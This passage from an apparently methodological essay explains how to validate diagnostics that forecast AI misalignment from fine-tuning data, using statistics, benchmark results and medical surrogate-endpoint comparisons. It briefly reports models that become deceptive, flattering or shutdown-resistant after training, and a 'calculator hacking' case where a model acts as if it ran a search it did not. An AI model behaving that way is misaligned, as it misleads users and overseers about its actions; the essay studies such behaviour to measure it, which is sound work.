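The diagnostic for each pair of values was the similarity of their representations before this training. Across four base models and two training methods, the best activation-based methods had a rank correlation of 0.45 with the measured effects, compared with 0.05 for text descriptions. With a correlation of 0.45, a diagnostic orders about 65% of pairs of effects correctly, which is useful but far from reliable.

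The table for one base model and training method has 3,185 entries, excluding each value's effect on itself. With n = 3,185, the interval for a correlation of 0.45 would be 0.42 to 0.48. But the 65 entries in each row come from the same trained model, so a bad training run would affect all of them. With n = 49, the number of trained models, the interval would be 0.18 to 0.66. The eight tables aren't independent replications either, because they use the same values and their average correlation with each other is 0.76.

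Neither n is exactly right, because the entries in a row are related but not identical. A Mantel test accounts for this by shuffling the names of the values in one table, leaving the rest of its structure intact, and recalculating the correlation. Repeating this thousands of times shows how often a similarity table with the same internal structure would match the effects by chance.

### Fixing the analysis and holding out cases

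Before training, the team should register the score and the analysis, and fix either the number of runs or a stopping rule, so that it can't stop when the correlation looks best.

The validation should then test the diagnostic on cases that weren't used to build it. What counts as a new case depends on the decision. In the running example, the team could fit a line to four of the datasets, predict the fifth, and repeat this for each dataset. The typical error (the square root of the average squared error) is 1.8 points, compared with 4.1 points from guessing the average of the other four. The 1.8-point error must be partly luck, because it is smaller than the 3 points of seed noise.

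Holding out whole sources makes the test much harder. Suppose again that A, B and C come from a textbook publisher and D and E from a web forum. A line fitted to the three textbook datasets predicts rates of 4% for D and 4.5% for E, but the actual rates were 9% and 10%. A developer who buys from a new source needs this harder test, because holding out a single dataset shows only how well the line predicts the rate for a familiar source.

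Chen and colleagues held out both models and datasets in AlignmentForecastBench, their forecasting benchmark. It covers 17 models, 32 fine-tuning datasets and 16 failure modes such as deception, flattery and resisting shutdown. Forecasters predict whether training a given model on a given dataset will make a given failure more common. To determine the outcome, Chen and colleagues gave the model 200 multiple-choice questions before and after training, with 20 answers to each. A failure counts as emerging if its rate rose significantly and by more than harmless training data typically raised it in that model.

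Their test questions combine the five most capable models with nine datasets, none of which appeared in the training questions. This imitates the situation of a developer who has seen how weaker models reacted to older data and must forecast how a stronger one will react to new data.

Chen and colleagues' choice of statistical method shows why it matters which cases a team holds out. Their validation set had new datasets but only the weaker models. On that set, flexible methods such as neural networks looked better than logistic regression, a simple method that turns a weighted sum of inputs into a probability. When they instead left out one training model at a time, logistic regression did best, and they chose it. It also did best on the five strong models, so a team that held out only datasets would have picked the wrong method.

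They also checked for leaks between training and testing. One test dataset had been among the data used to set the threshold for what counts as a failure. Recalculating the threshold without it changed eight of the 426 test labels and barely affected the results.

### Baselines and forecast scores

Their best forecaster combines four numbers:

- The failure mode's base rate, meaning how often it emerged in the training questions.
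- A language model's rating of how consistently the dataset pushes toward that failure.
- The highest such rating that the dataset received for any failure mode.
- How often the target model already showed the failure before training.

Chen and colleagues score the forecasts by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. If you pick at random one test question where the failure emerged and one where it didn't, AUROC is the probability that the forecaster gave the first a higher probability than the second. A perfect forecaster scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5. The test set has 95 questions where the failure emerged and 331 where it didn't.

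AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. A developer acting on a 30% forecast also needs to know whether failures forecast at 30% happen about 30% of the time. The Brier score takes this into account. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counted as 1 if the failure emerges and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the failure emerges and 0.49 if it doesn't.

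| Forecaster | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Same forecast of 22% for every question | 0.50 | 0.173 |
| Target model's own rate before training | 0.41 | not reported |
| Best language model asked directly | 0.65 | not reported |
| Failure mode's base rate | 0.71 | 0.153 |
| Language model given the four numbers | 0.79 | 0.206 |
| Trained combination of the four numbers | 0.80 | 0.134 |

The first row is a useful reference point because 22% of the test failures emerged, so a forecaster that always predicts "no" would be right 78% of the time. Plain accuracy would therefore make a useless forecaster look good.

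Chen and colleagues found that a target model's starting rate of a failure predicts worse than chance whether that failure will emerge. Within a single failure mode, the models in which the failure emerged tended to have started with slightly lower rates. They attribute this mostly to the scoring, which counts only the gain over the starting rate, and not to a ceiling, since the starting rates were only about 3%. The failure mode's base rate, which doesn't depend on the dataset or the model, predicts better than every language model they asked for a direct forecast. If they had compared their method only with those language models, its advantage would have looked much larger.

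The fifth row shows why a team should report more than one score. GPT-5.6 Sol, given the four numbers without the trained formula, ranks the questions almost as well as the best forecaster. But its probabilities are so far off that its Brier score is worse than the score from always predicting 22%.

A developer choosing a dataset has one model in mind, so the most relevant AUROC would keep both the model and the failure mode fixed. The base rate's AUROC of 0.71 comes entirely from some failures being more common than others. Within a single failure mode it is exactly 0.5, because the base rate gives every dataset the same forecast. The full forecaster scores 0.79 within failure modes, which suggests that reading the data helps. But part of that score may come from telling models apart, because the base rate and the target model's prior rate together already score 0.70, and neither depends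 on the dataset.

### How many cases lie behind 426 questions

The 426 test questions come from only 27 fine-tuned models, each tested for 15 or 16 failures. Chen and colleagues made these from five base models and nine datasets, but did not train every base model on every dataset. Six of the datasets are versions of one collection of conversations, UltraChat, and three of those six have varying amounts of flattery mixed in. The test therefore covers about four separate sources of data.

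The published error bar for the AUROC of 0.80 runs from 0.77 to 0.83, one standard error either way. It comes from resampling the 426 questions as if they were independent, so it mostly reflects which questions happened to be in the test. Chen and colleagues also repeated the whole procedure with 200 random choices of which models and datasets to hold out, which gives a better guide to performance on new models and datasets. The AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.90, with a median of 0.82. Even 0.71 is well above chance, which is good evidence that the forecaster works to some extent on new combinations of models and datasets. But these splits reuse the same 17 models and 32 datasets, so they don't test the forecaster on a very different kind of data.

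The paper also reports a correlation of 0.79 between a dataset's highest rating and the number of failure modes that emerged after training on it. It does not state the sample size, but if all 32 datasets were included, the 95% confidence interval from Fisher's transformation would be 0.61 to 0.89. However, 16 of the 32 are variants of two collections, UltraChat and Dolci. Counting each collection once leaves 18 cases and would widen the interval to 0.51 to 0.92.

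The mix of datasets also matters, because ten were written to teach a specific failure and six to be harmless. Two equal clusters 3.9 within-cluster standard deviations apart on both axes would produce a correlation of 0.79 even if the rating were useless within each cluster. The correlation is therefore good evidence that the rating separates deliberately flawed data from clean data, but much weaker evidence that it can rank two ordinary datasets.

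### Using the forecasts to filter data

A forecaster that passes these tests still might not help anyone improve a dataset. Chen and colleagues tested whether theirs could by filtering suspect conversations out of a set of 1,000 from UltraChat, fine-tuning on the rest, and measuring how much misalignment the training added. Their first control deleted half of the conversations at random. The filter had removed only 244, so the two training sets differed in size as well as in how conversations were chosen for deletion. They therefore added a second control that deleted 244 conversations at random.

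The table gives the average percentage-point increase in the share of misaligned answers on the multiple-choice questions. A fourth model showed almost no misalignment under any method.

| Model | No filtering | Forecast-based filter | Same number deleted at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 2.05 | 0.92 | 4.08 |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 1.30 | 1.04 | 1.71 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1.28 | 1.17 | 0.73 |

The filter would seem to work on all three models without the second control, random deletion, but it beats random deletion on two and loses to it on GPT-4.1. Random deletion also doubled the added misalignment in Qwen3.5-4B, which is hard to explain except as noise or an effect of having less data. If noise can move the result by 2 points, the filter's improvement of 1.13 points on the same model isn't convincing.

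The audit with simulated conversations has a similar problem. For each version of the data, it used 1,500 conversations with GPT-4.1, from 100 starting instructions for each of 15 failure modes. A language model rated how concerning each conversation was from 1 to 10. The interval for the 0.09 increase with filtered data was −0.20 to 0.40 after allowing for the similarity between conversations about the same failure mode. In shorter conversations, the filtered data did slightly worse than the unfiltered.

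Even that wider interval leaves out variation between fine-tuning seeds, because GPT-4.1 was fine-tuned only once on each version of the data. The 1,500 conversations measure one filtered model and one unfiltered model quite precisely, but another seed might have reversed their order.

The filter did better when there was more to remove. When flattering answers made up 10% of the data, it reduced the added misalignment by 26% in one model and 59% in another. Ordinary UltraChat data may contain too little harmful material for any filter to show a clear benefit.

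### How medicine tests a substitute outcome

Medical researchers have dealt with a closely related problem for decades. A trial of a cancer drug would ideally measure how long patients live, but that can take many years, so trials often measure a surrogate endpoint, such as the time until the tumour grows. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial protocols (SPIRIT-Surrogate)* (Manyara, Davies and colleagues, 2024) defines a surrogate endpoint as one that trials use in place of measuring patients' wellbeing, functioning or survival directly. An alignment diagnostic also stands in for an outcome that is slow or expensive to observe, although it is measured before training, whereas a surrogate is measured after treatment starts.

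The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the first formal test of a surrogate in 1989. Weir and Taylor (2022) explain in *Informed decision‐making* that Prentice required the surrogate to capture the treatment's whole effect on the true outcome. Once the surrogate is known, knowing which treatment a patient received should not improve the prediction of that outcome. For a diagnostic, this would mean that two datasets with the same score have the same expected outcome, even if a developer filtered one of them to reach that score. The invented diagnostic that reacts to swear words would fail this test.

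Few surrogates could meet such a strict standard, so researchers now usually measure how strongly a surrogate is related to survival at two levels. At the patient level, they check whether patients who do better on the surrogate also live longer. At the trial level, they check whether treatments with larger effects on the surrogate also have larger effects on survival, using each randomised trial as one data point. According to *Use of surrogate endpoints in health technology assessment and reimbursement of treatments*, agencies that decide which treatments to fund consider the trial-level evidence the most important.

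The two levels can disagree because a treatment may change the surrogate without changing whatever makes it predictive. For example, healthier patients may have slower-growing tumours and also live longer, but a drug that slows the tumour might have side effects that cancel the benefit. Kemp and Prasad (2017), in *Surrogate endpoints in oncology*, describe bevacizumab, which US regulators approved for a type of breast cancer in 2008 because it delayed tumour growth by 5.9 months. Later trials found no improvement in survival or quality of life and considerably more toxicity, and regulators withdrew the approval in 2011. Kemp and Prasad also cite a follow-up of 36 cancer drugs approved based on surrogates. Five later improved survival in a randomised trial, 18 did not, and the effect of the other 13 remained unknown.

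Simon, Ligtvoet and colleagues (2024), in *End Point Surrogacy in First-Line Chronic Lymphocytic Leukemia*, asked whether the time until the disease progresses can stand in for survival. They make a familiar error by reporting a correlation above 0.9 as patient-level when they calculated it from the survival rates of whole trials, which makes it a correlation between group averages. A model fitted to individual patients gave a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.52 for older chemotherapy-based treatments and 0.91 for newer targeted drugs.

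At the trial level, the correlation between the two treatment effects was 0.75, with a published 95% interval of 0.74 to 0.76. That interval matches Fisher's formula with n = 8,065, the number of patients. But the plot has only 21 points, one per treatment comparison. With n = 21, the interval is roughly 0.47 to 0.89.

The difference matters because Germany's institute for assessing treatments, IQWiG, applies its thresholds to the ends of the interval. As Kemp and Prasad explain, it considers a surrogate proven if the lower limit is at least 0.85 and disproven if the upper limit is at most 0.7. With 21 comparisons, the leukaemia result is unclear, as Simon and colleagues also conclude. They call the correlation of 0.88 between remaining cancer cells after treatment and time to progression strong, but it rests on nine comparisons. Its interval is about 0.52 to 0.97, so it is also unclear by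 IQWiG's rule.

A similar rule would suit alignment diagnostics, although the thresholds are arbitrary. It would be demanding, since a team that observed a correlation of 0.9 would need 86 cases for the lower limit to reach 0.85, compared with 15 cases if it observed 0.95.

Kemp and Prasad argue that a surrogate is valid only for the tumour type, treatment stage and drug class in which researchers tested it. A diagnostic validated on one model family and one fine-tuning method is likewise valid only for that family and method. Manyara and colleagues advise trials that rely on a surrogate to consider recording the true outcome as well. Similarly, a developer who uses a diagnostic should keep auditing the trained models, since each audit adds a case to the validation.

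### Changing the score by experiment

To make the equivalent of the trial-level plot for datasets, the team edits each dataset to change its score, then trains one model on the original and one on the edited version. Each dataset gives one point, with the change in score on one axis and the change in misalignment on the other. This tests whether changing the score also changes misalignment, which the team needs to know before it uses the score to clean data.

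Choosing which datasets to edit by coin toss makes the comparison fair. If the team chose them itself, it might pick the ones that looked easiest to improve. With a coin toss, the edited and unedited groups differ only by chance before the edit, even in properties that nobody thought to measure. In the running example, the forum datasets have both high scores and bad outcomes, and no analysis of five points can separate the score from the source. Under random assignment, forum and textbook datasets are equally likely to be edited, so the source can't systematically favour either group.

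Random assignment doesn't show which part of the edit mattered. Deleting the highest-scoring examples also makes the dataset smaller and may change its topics or the length of its answers. To control for size, the team can compare each edited dataset with a version from which it deleted the same number of examples at random. It can also use several kinds of edit, such as deleting, rewriting and replacing examples. If equal changes in score lead to equal changes in behaviour across all these edits, the score is probably tracking something that affects behaviour. If deleting harmful advice improves behaviour but deleting swear words doesn't, the score is mixing two things that affect behaviour differently.

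Such an experiment also needs enough datasets. Suppose the team makes two versions of each of 12 datasets, one filtered by score and one with random deletions, and trains one model on each of the 24 versions. With seed noise of 3 points, the difference between two models has a standard deviation of 3 × √2 = 4.2 points from noise alone. The experiment would have 80% power only if the filter lowered the misalignment rate by nearly 4 points on average, and the average rate in the running example is only 5.6%. Detecting a 2-point reduction with the same power would take almost 40 datasets, or about 80 runs.

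## What decisions a small-sample result can support

Few teams can do 80 training runs to validate a score, so most will have to decide what to do with the score after far fewer runs. For a new dataset, they need a predicted misalignment rate and an idea of how wrong that prediction could be.

### From a correlation to a prediction

For a new dataset with a score of 3, the line fitted to the running example (rate = −0.7 + 2.1 × score) predicts 5.6%. A 95% prediction interval is a range meant to contain the rate that the team will measure on that one dataset. Penn State's *Prediction Interval for a New Response* gives the formula:

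$$\hat{y} \pm t\,\sqrt{\text{MSE}\left(1 + \frac{1}{n} + \frac{(x-\bar{x})^2}{\sum (x_i-\bar{x})^2}\right)}$$

MSE is the sum of the squared distances from the line divided by n − 2, or 9.1/3 = 3.03. The multiplier t is 3.18 for five cases and approaches 1.96 as n grows. Inside the brackets, the 1 represents the scatter of single datasets around the line, 1/n represents the uncertainty about the line's height, and the last term represents the uncertainty about its slope. At the mean score of 3, the last term is zero, so the margin is 3.18 × √(3.03 × 1.2) = 6.1 points and the interval runs from −0.5% to 11.7%.

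Without the diagnostic, the team would have to use the average of the five rates as its prediction, with an interval from −5.5% to 16.7%. The score narrows that interval by almost half. But the team wants to know whether a dataset will push the rate above 5%.

| Score | Predicted rate (%) | 95% prediction interval (%) | Chance of exceeding 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.4 | −5.6 to 8.4 | 10% |
| 2 | 3.5 | −2.8 to 9.8 | 25% |
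| 3 | 5.6 | −0.5 to 11.7 | 61% |
| 4 | 7.7 | 1.4 to 14.0 | 87% |
| 5 | 9.8 | 2.8 to 16.8 | 94% |
| 6 | 11.9 | 3.9 to 19.9 | 96% |

Every interval in the table includes 5%. Adding datasets would narrow the intervals only up to a point, because the 1 in the brackets doesn't shrink. With 100 datasets and the same scatter, the margin at the mean score would still be about 3.5 points. The shaded band that many papers draw around a fitted line usually leaves out the 1. It shows the uncertainty about the average rate of all datasets with a given score (3.1 to 8.1% at a score of 3), so it makes the diagnostic look more accurate than it is for a single dataset.

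A misalignment rate can't be negative, so the negative limits show that the model behind the formula is wrong. It assumes a straight line with normally distributed scatter of the same size at every score, but rates near zero have less room to vary. Cutting the interval off at zero would only hide the problem. Fitting the line to the logarithms of the rates keeps the limits positive and gives 1.5 to 14.6% at a score of 3. The correlation is 0.91 on either scale, so these five points can't show which model is better.

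The choice between the straight-line and logarithmic fits matters much more at a score of 6, where the straight line gives 3.9 to 19.9% and the logarithmic fit gives 3.4 to 71%. None of the five datasets scored above 5, so both intervals are extrapolations. The course notes *Prediction and Robustness* advise against extrapolating because the data contain no evidence that the relationship stays linear outside the observed range. The formula widens the interval for distant scores to allow for error in the slope, but it doesn't allow for a curved relationship. Under both fits, the chance that the rate exceeds 5% is about 95%, so the team has reason to be wary of the dataset but doesn't have a usable estimate of the rate.

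### A correlation of 0.91 and a 21-fold error

Predictions can be poor despite a high correlation, even in a much larger sample. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, forecast how often new OpenAI models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with the previous model, had the new model write the next reply, and counted how often it misbehaved. The statistical problem is the same as for a diagnostic, although this method requires a trained model and so isn't a diagnostic in the sense used here.

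Across 20 kinds of misbehaviour and three releases, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues fixed the forecasts before looking at the actual rates. On average, these forecasts were no better than assuming that the previous model's rates would continue (p = 0.66). The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator but acts as if it had run a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2.

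The correlation is probably high because some kinds of misbehaviour are much more common than others in every model. A forecast can get a high r just by separating the common kinds from the rare ones, and so can one that reuses last year's rates. The simulation was more useful for predicting the direction of change. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast correctly predicted whether it rose or fell 84% of the time. That is accurate enough for deciding which behaviours to watch after release, but not for promising that a behaviour will stay below some rate.

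### Choosing what to test first

The essay *How Should We Critique Research?* proposes judging a criticism of a study by how likely it is to change a decision based on the study. By this standard, the objection that "n is only 5" can be fatal or trivial, depending on the decision.

A correlation from five cases, or even an educated guess, is enough to choose the order in which to try datasets if every model will be audited anyway. Suppose a team has ten candidate datasets, two of which would give an acceptable model, and it trains and audits models one at a time until it finds one. In random order, it needs 3.7 runs on average. A perfect diagnostic would reduce this to one run, and a weak one would reduce it by less. A useless diagnostic would leave the average at 3.7, so the team would lose only the few minutes it took to compute the scores. Even if the diagnostic ranked the datasets exactly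 backwards, the team would need at most nine runs, and the audits would still reject the bad models.

If the budget covers only three runs, the team will use the diagnostic to reject seven datasets without testing them, and won't find out whether any of those rejections were wrong. Spending one of the three runs on a low-ranked dataset would provide some check.

### When a low score could replace an audit

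Skipping an audit is riskier, because nothing later in the process will catch a mistake. Whether skipping makes sense depends on costs. Suppose an audit costs $20,000, and releasing a misaligned model without one costs $400,000. An audit that always finds the problem is worth its price if the chance that the model is misaligned exceeds 20,000/400,000, or 5%.

Doctors face the same choice when they decide whom to treat. *Decision curve analysis revisited* derives the general rule, which is to treat a patient if the probability of disease is above L/(L + P). L is the loss from treating a healthy patient, and P is the gain from treating a sick one. In the audit example, L is $20,000 and P is $380,000, which again gives 5%. The rule can also be used to infer from someone's threshold how they weigh the two errors. Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008), in *Extensions to decision curve analysis,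 a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests*, consider a man who would have a biopsy only if his risk of prostate cancer were at least 20%. He implicitly regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

The team also needs a base rate to apply the rule. Suppose 20 of every 100 datasets lead to a misaligned model, defined here as one with a rate above 5%. The team plans to audit only the models whose datasets score above a cutoff, and 60 of the 80 harmless datasets score below it.

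| Policy | Audits | Misaligned models missed | Cost per 100 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audit every model | 100 | 0 | $2.00 million |
| Audit none | 0 | 20 | $8.00 million |
| Audit above the cutoff, which catches 16 of 20 | 36 | 4 | $2.32 million |
| Audit above the cutoff, which catches 18 of 20 | 38 | 2 | $1.56 million |

Using a diagnostic that catches 80% of the bad datasets is worse than auditing everything without one, while using one that catches 90% saves $440,000. The two approaches break even when 5% of the unaudited models are misaligned, which corresponds to a miss rate of 15.8%, or about 3.2 of the 20 bad datasets. If only 3 of every 100 datasets were bad, the same costs would favour auditing none, even without a diagnostic. The base rate therefore has to come from the datasets the team actually encounters, not from a validation set with added harmful examples.

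In the running example, a cutoff between 3 and 4 separates D and E, the two datasets with rates above 5%, from the other three. But the team would have chosen that cutoff after seeing the outcomes.

Even if the team had fixed the cutoff in advance, catching both bad datasets would be compatible with a true miss rate as high as 78%. The fitted line leaves a 10% chance that a dataset with a score of 1 exceeds the limit, so at these costs the team should still audit every model.

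People disagree about how much evidence is enough. Some decision theorists hold that one should choose the option with the best expected result, whether one is 51% or 99% sure that it is the best. Vickers and colleagues reply that people may reasonably want more certainty before they abandon an accepted practice, such as auditing. The table shows what each view would require if the diagnostic never misses a bad dataset in the test. The "best estimate" column is based on the assumption that all miss rates are equally likely before the test, which gives an expected miss rate of 1/(k + 2) after k catches with no misses. Both columns take the other figures in the example as known.

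| Cost of a miss | Highest acceptable miss rate | Catches needed, best estimate | Catches needed, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400,000 | 15.8% | 5 | 18 |
| $4 million | 1.5% | 65 | 198 |

If 20% of datasets are bad, finding 18 bad ones takes about 90 randomly chosen datasets. A single miss in the test would raise all these numbers. If a failure would cost far more than $4 million, no feasible validation would justify skipping the audit.

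If nobody will audit the model, approving a training run because its dataset has a low score requires the same held-out evidence. If an audit follows, much weaker evidence is enough, because a wrong approval usually wastes only the run. This does not apply to a model that could do damage during training or testing.

### The defence of small samples

The best-known arguments for small studies come from medicine and psychology. Bacchetti (2010) argues in *Current sample size conventions* that there is no sample size below which a study becomes worthless. Each additional case adds less than the one before, so halving a sample keeps more than half of the study's expected value. He suggests choosing the sample size by cost and, for a new idea, recommends the n that minimises total cost divided by √n. If the set-up costs F and each case costs c, that n is F/c. A team whose set-up costs as much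 as eight training runs would therefore train on eight datasets.

Small validations are worth running because training runs are expensive and some information is better than none, but this doesn't make the resulting interval any narrower. The argument that halving a sample loses less than half its power also seems to fail for correlations over very few cases, because their precision depends on n − 3. Going from ten datasets to five reduces n − 3 from 7 to 2. If the true correlation is 0.7, the approximate chance of detecting it falls from 63% to 23%, which is less than half. Three more datasets would raise it to 49%, so a team that can afford eight shouldn't stop at five.

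The tutorial *How Many Participants Do We Have to Include in Properly Powered Experiments?* takes the opposite view, because small studies mostly miss real effects and exaggerate those they find. Bacchetti wants researchers to report estimates and intervals instead of asking only whether p is below 0.05. Reporting this way would remove much of the exaggeration, but only if teams also publish disappointing results.

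A mechanism known in advance is a stronger argument because it adds evidence that isn't in the plot. If earlier experiments lead a team to assign a 50% probability to its score correlating positively with misalignment, the Bayes factor of 5.3 from the running example raises that probability to 84%.

A theory that predicts the actual rates can gain even more support. Suppose it gets all five rates right to within 2 points, when they could have been anywhere from 0 to 20%. The chance of doing so by luck is at most 0.2⁵, or 1 in 3,125, compared with 1 in 120 for a perfect ranking. An explanation that somebody thinks of after seeing the plot gets none of this support. Even when a mechanism is well supported, the team can't tell from it how many bad datasets a given cutoff will miss.

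Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, point out that some of psychology's most durable findings came from very few people. Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and vision studies often have two or three observers. These studies work because they take many precise measurements of each person and compare the results with a quantitative theory, so each person serves as a replication of the whole experiment.

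In a correlation over five datasets, no single dataset shows the relation between score and misalignment rate. A design closer to what Smith and Little defend would replace some of the examples in each dataset to set its score to five different levels, and train a model at each level. If the misalignment rate followed the same curve in all five datasets, that would be five replications. This design would take 25 training runs, so only its number of datasets is small.

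An early result from a small sample can justify a larger test. Diagnostics need no training of their own, so researchers can try twenty of them on the same five trained models. The most promising one is then worth validating properly on new cases.

### Stronger models and new training methods

All the intervals above assume that the next case resembles the old ones, with the same model and training method. No formula can widen them by the right amount for a model that doesn't exist yet. Suppose the team moves to a stronger model that misbehaves twice as often at every score. The ranking of datasets would stay the same, but the expected rate for a dataset with a score of 2 would rise from 3.5% to 7%, and that dataset would still pass a cutoff chosen for the old model. Some changes make the predicted rates wrong without affecting the ranking, though others could change the ranking too.

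When Williams and colleagues replaced recent ChatGPT conversations with public ones from 2023 and 2024, the typical error of their forecasts grew from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. They warn that their results across the GPT-5 series are not evidence about models with substantially new abilities, such as new tools. Simulations can also miss rare failures. A failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million.

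Chen and colleagues tested their forecaster on stronger models than those it learned from, but only with supervised fine-tuning (training a model to imitate sample answers) on 1,000 examples. They list reinforcement learning, larger datasets and deliberately disguised data as untested.

A team can check for a shift by training the new model on a few of the old datasets. With three datasets, seed noise alone would give the average difference between the old and new models a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so the team could reliably detect only a shift well above 5 points. The check is still worth doing because large shifts are the most dangerous. Until the team has these results, it should treat the old validation as a reason to try the diagnostic on the new model, and keep auditing.

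### Reporting a small study

Readers need enough detail to match a result to their own decision, so a paper should plot every case and state n, how the researchers chose the cases, the interval for the correlation, the number of seeds and every diagnostic they tried.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) is a good example of restraint. In subliminal learning, a "student" model picks up a trait from a "teacher" model by training on unrelated text that the teacher wrote. In one experiment, Zhao and Zhong told a teacher that it loved two colours, had it write lists of numbers, and fine-tuned a student on the lists. They measured how much more likely the student was to name each colour as its favourite than a control student whose teacher was told that it loved two unnamed colours.

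Before training any students, the researchers computed how similarly the two colours in each pair affected the teacher's internal activations. They then fixed a list of 100 pairs, drawn at random, with 50 from those with similar effects and 50 from those with opposed effects. The main outcome, also chosen in advance, was the average rank of a pair's two colours among 30 colours ordered by how much each had gained. This averaged 6.3 for similar pairs and 7.5 for opposed pairs, where 1 is best.

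Zhao and Zhong gave neither tests nor intervals for this experiment with 100 students, because the same colours recur in many pairs, all the students share one control, and each pair has only one seed and one order of naming the colours. Instead, for each of the 30 colours, they removed every pair containing that colour and recalculated the difference. The difference kept its sign every time and ranged from 0.8 to 2.0 ranks. They state that this range is not a confidence interval, and they limit their conclusions to these colours and this training recipe. Removing a whole colour is a better check than removing one pair, because pairs that share a colour are related. A team validating a diagnostic could similarly remove one data source or one model family at a time.

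The paper's order of presentation is less cautious. The main text features the gap between the two colours' gains, on which the groups differ more clearly, while the outcome chosen in advance is in the appendix. The appendix does label the gap as exploratory.

The wording of a claim should match the decision it can support. Three versions, the last two with invented results, might read:

1. **Association:** "In five datasets from two sources, with one training run each, higher scores went with higher misalignment rates (r = 0.91, 95% interval 0.14 to 0.99). We tried one diagnostic. We have not tested it on new datasets."
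2. **Ordering:** "In 24 new datasets, the score correlated with the misalignment rate at r = 0.70 (95% interval 0.41 to 0.86). We suggest using it to decide which datasets to test first with this model. It does not replace an audit."
3. **Skipping an audit:** "We fixed a cutoff in advance and tested it on 90 randomly chosen new datasets. It caught all 18 that led to rates above 5%, so the miss rate is probably below 16%. At our costs, this justifies skipping the audit for datasets below the cutoff, for this model and this fine-tuning method only."
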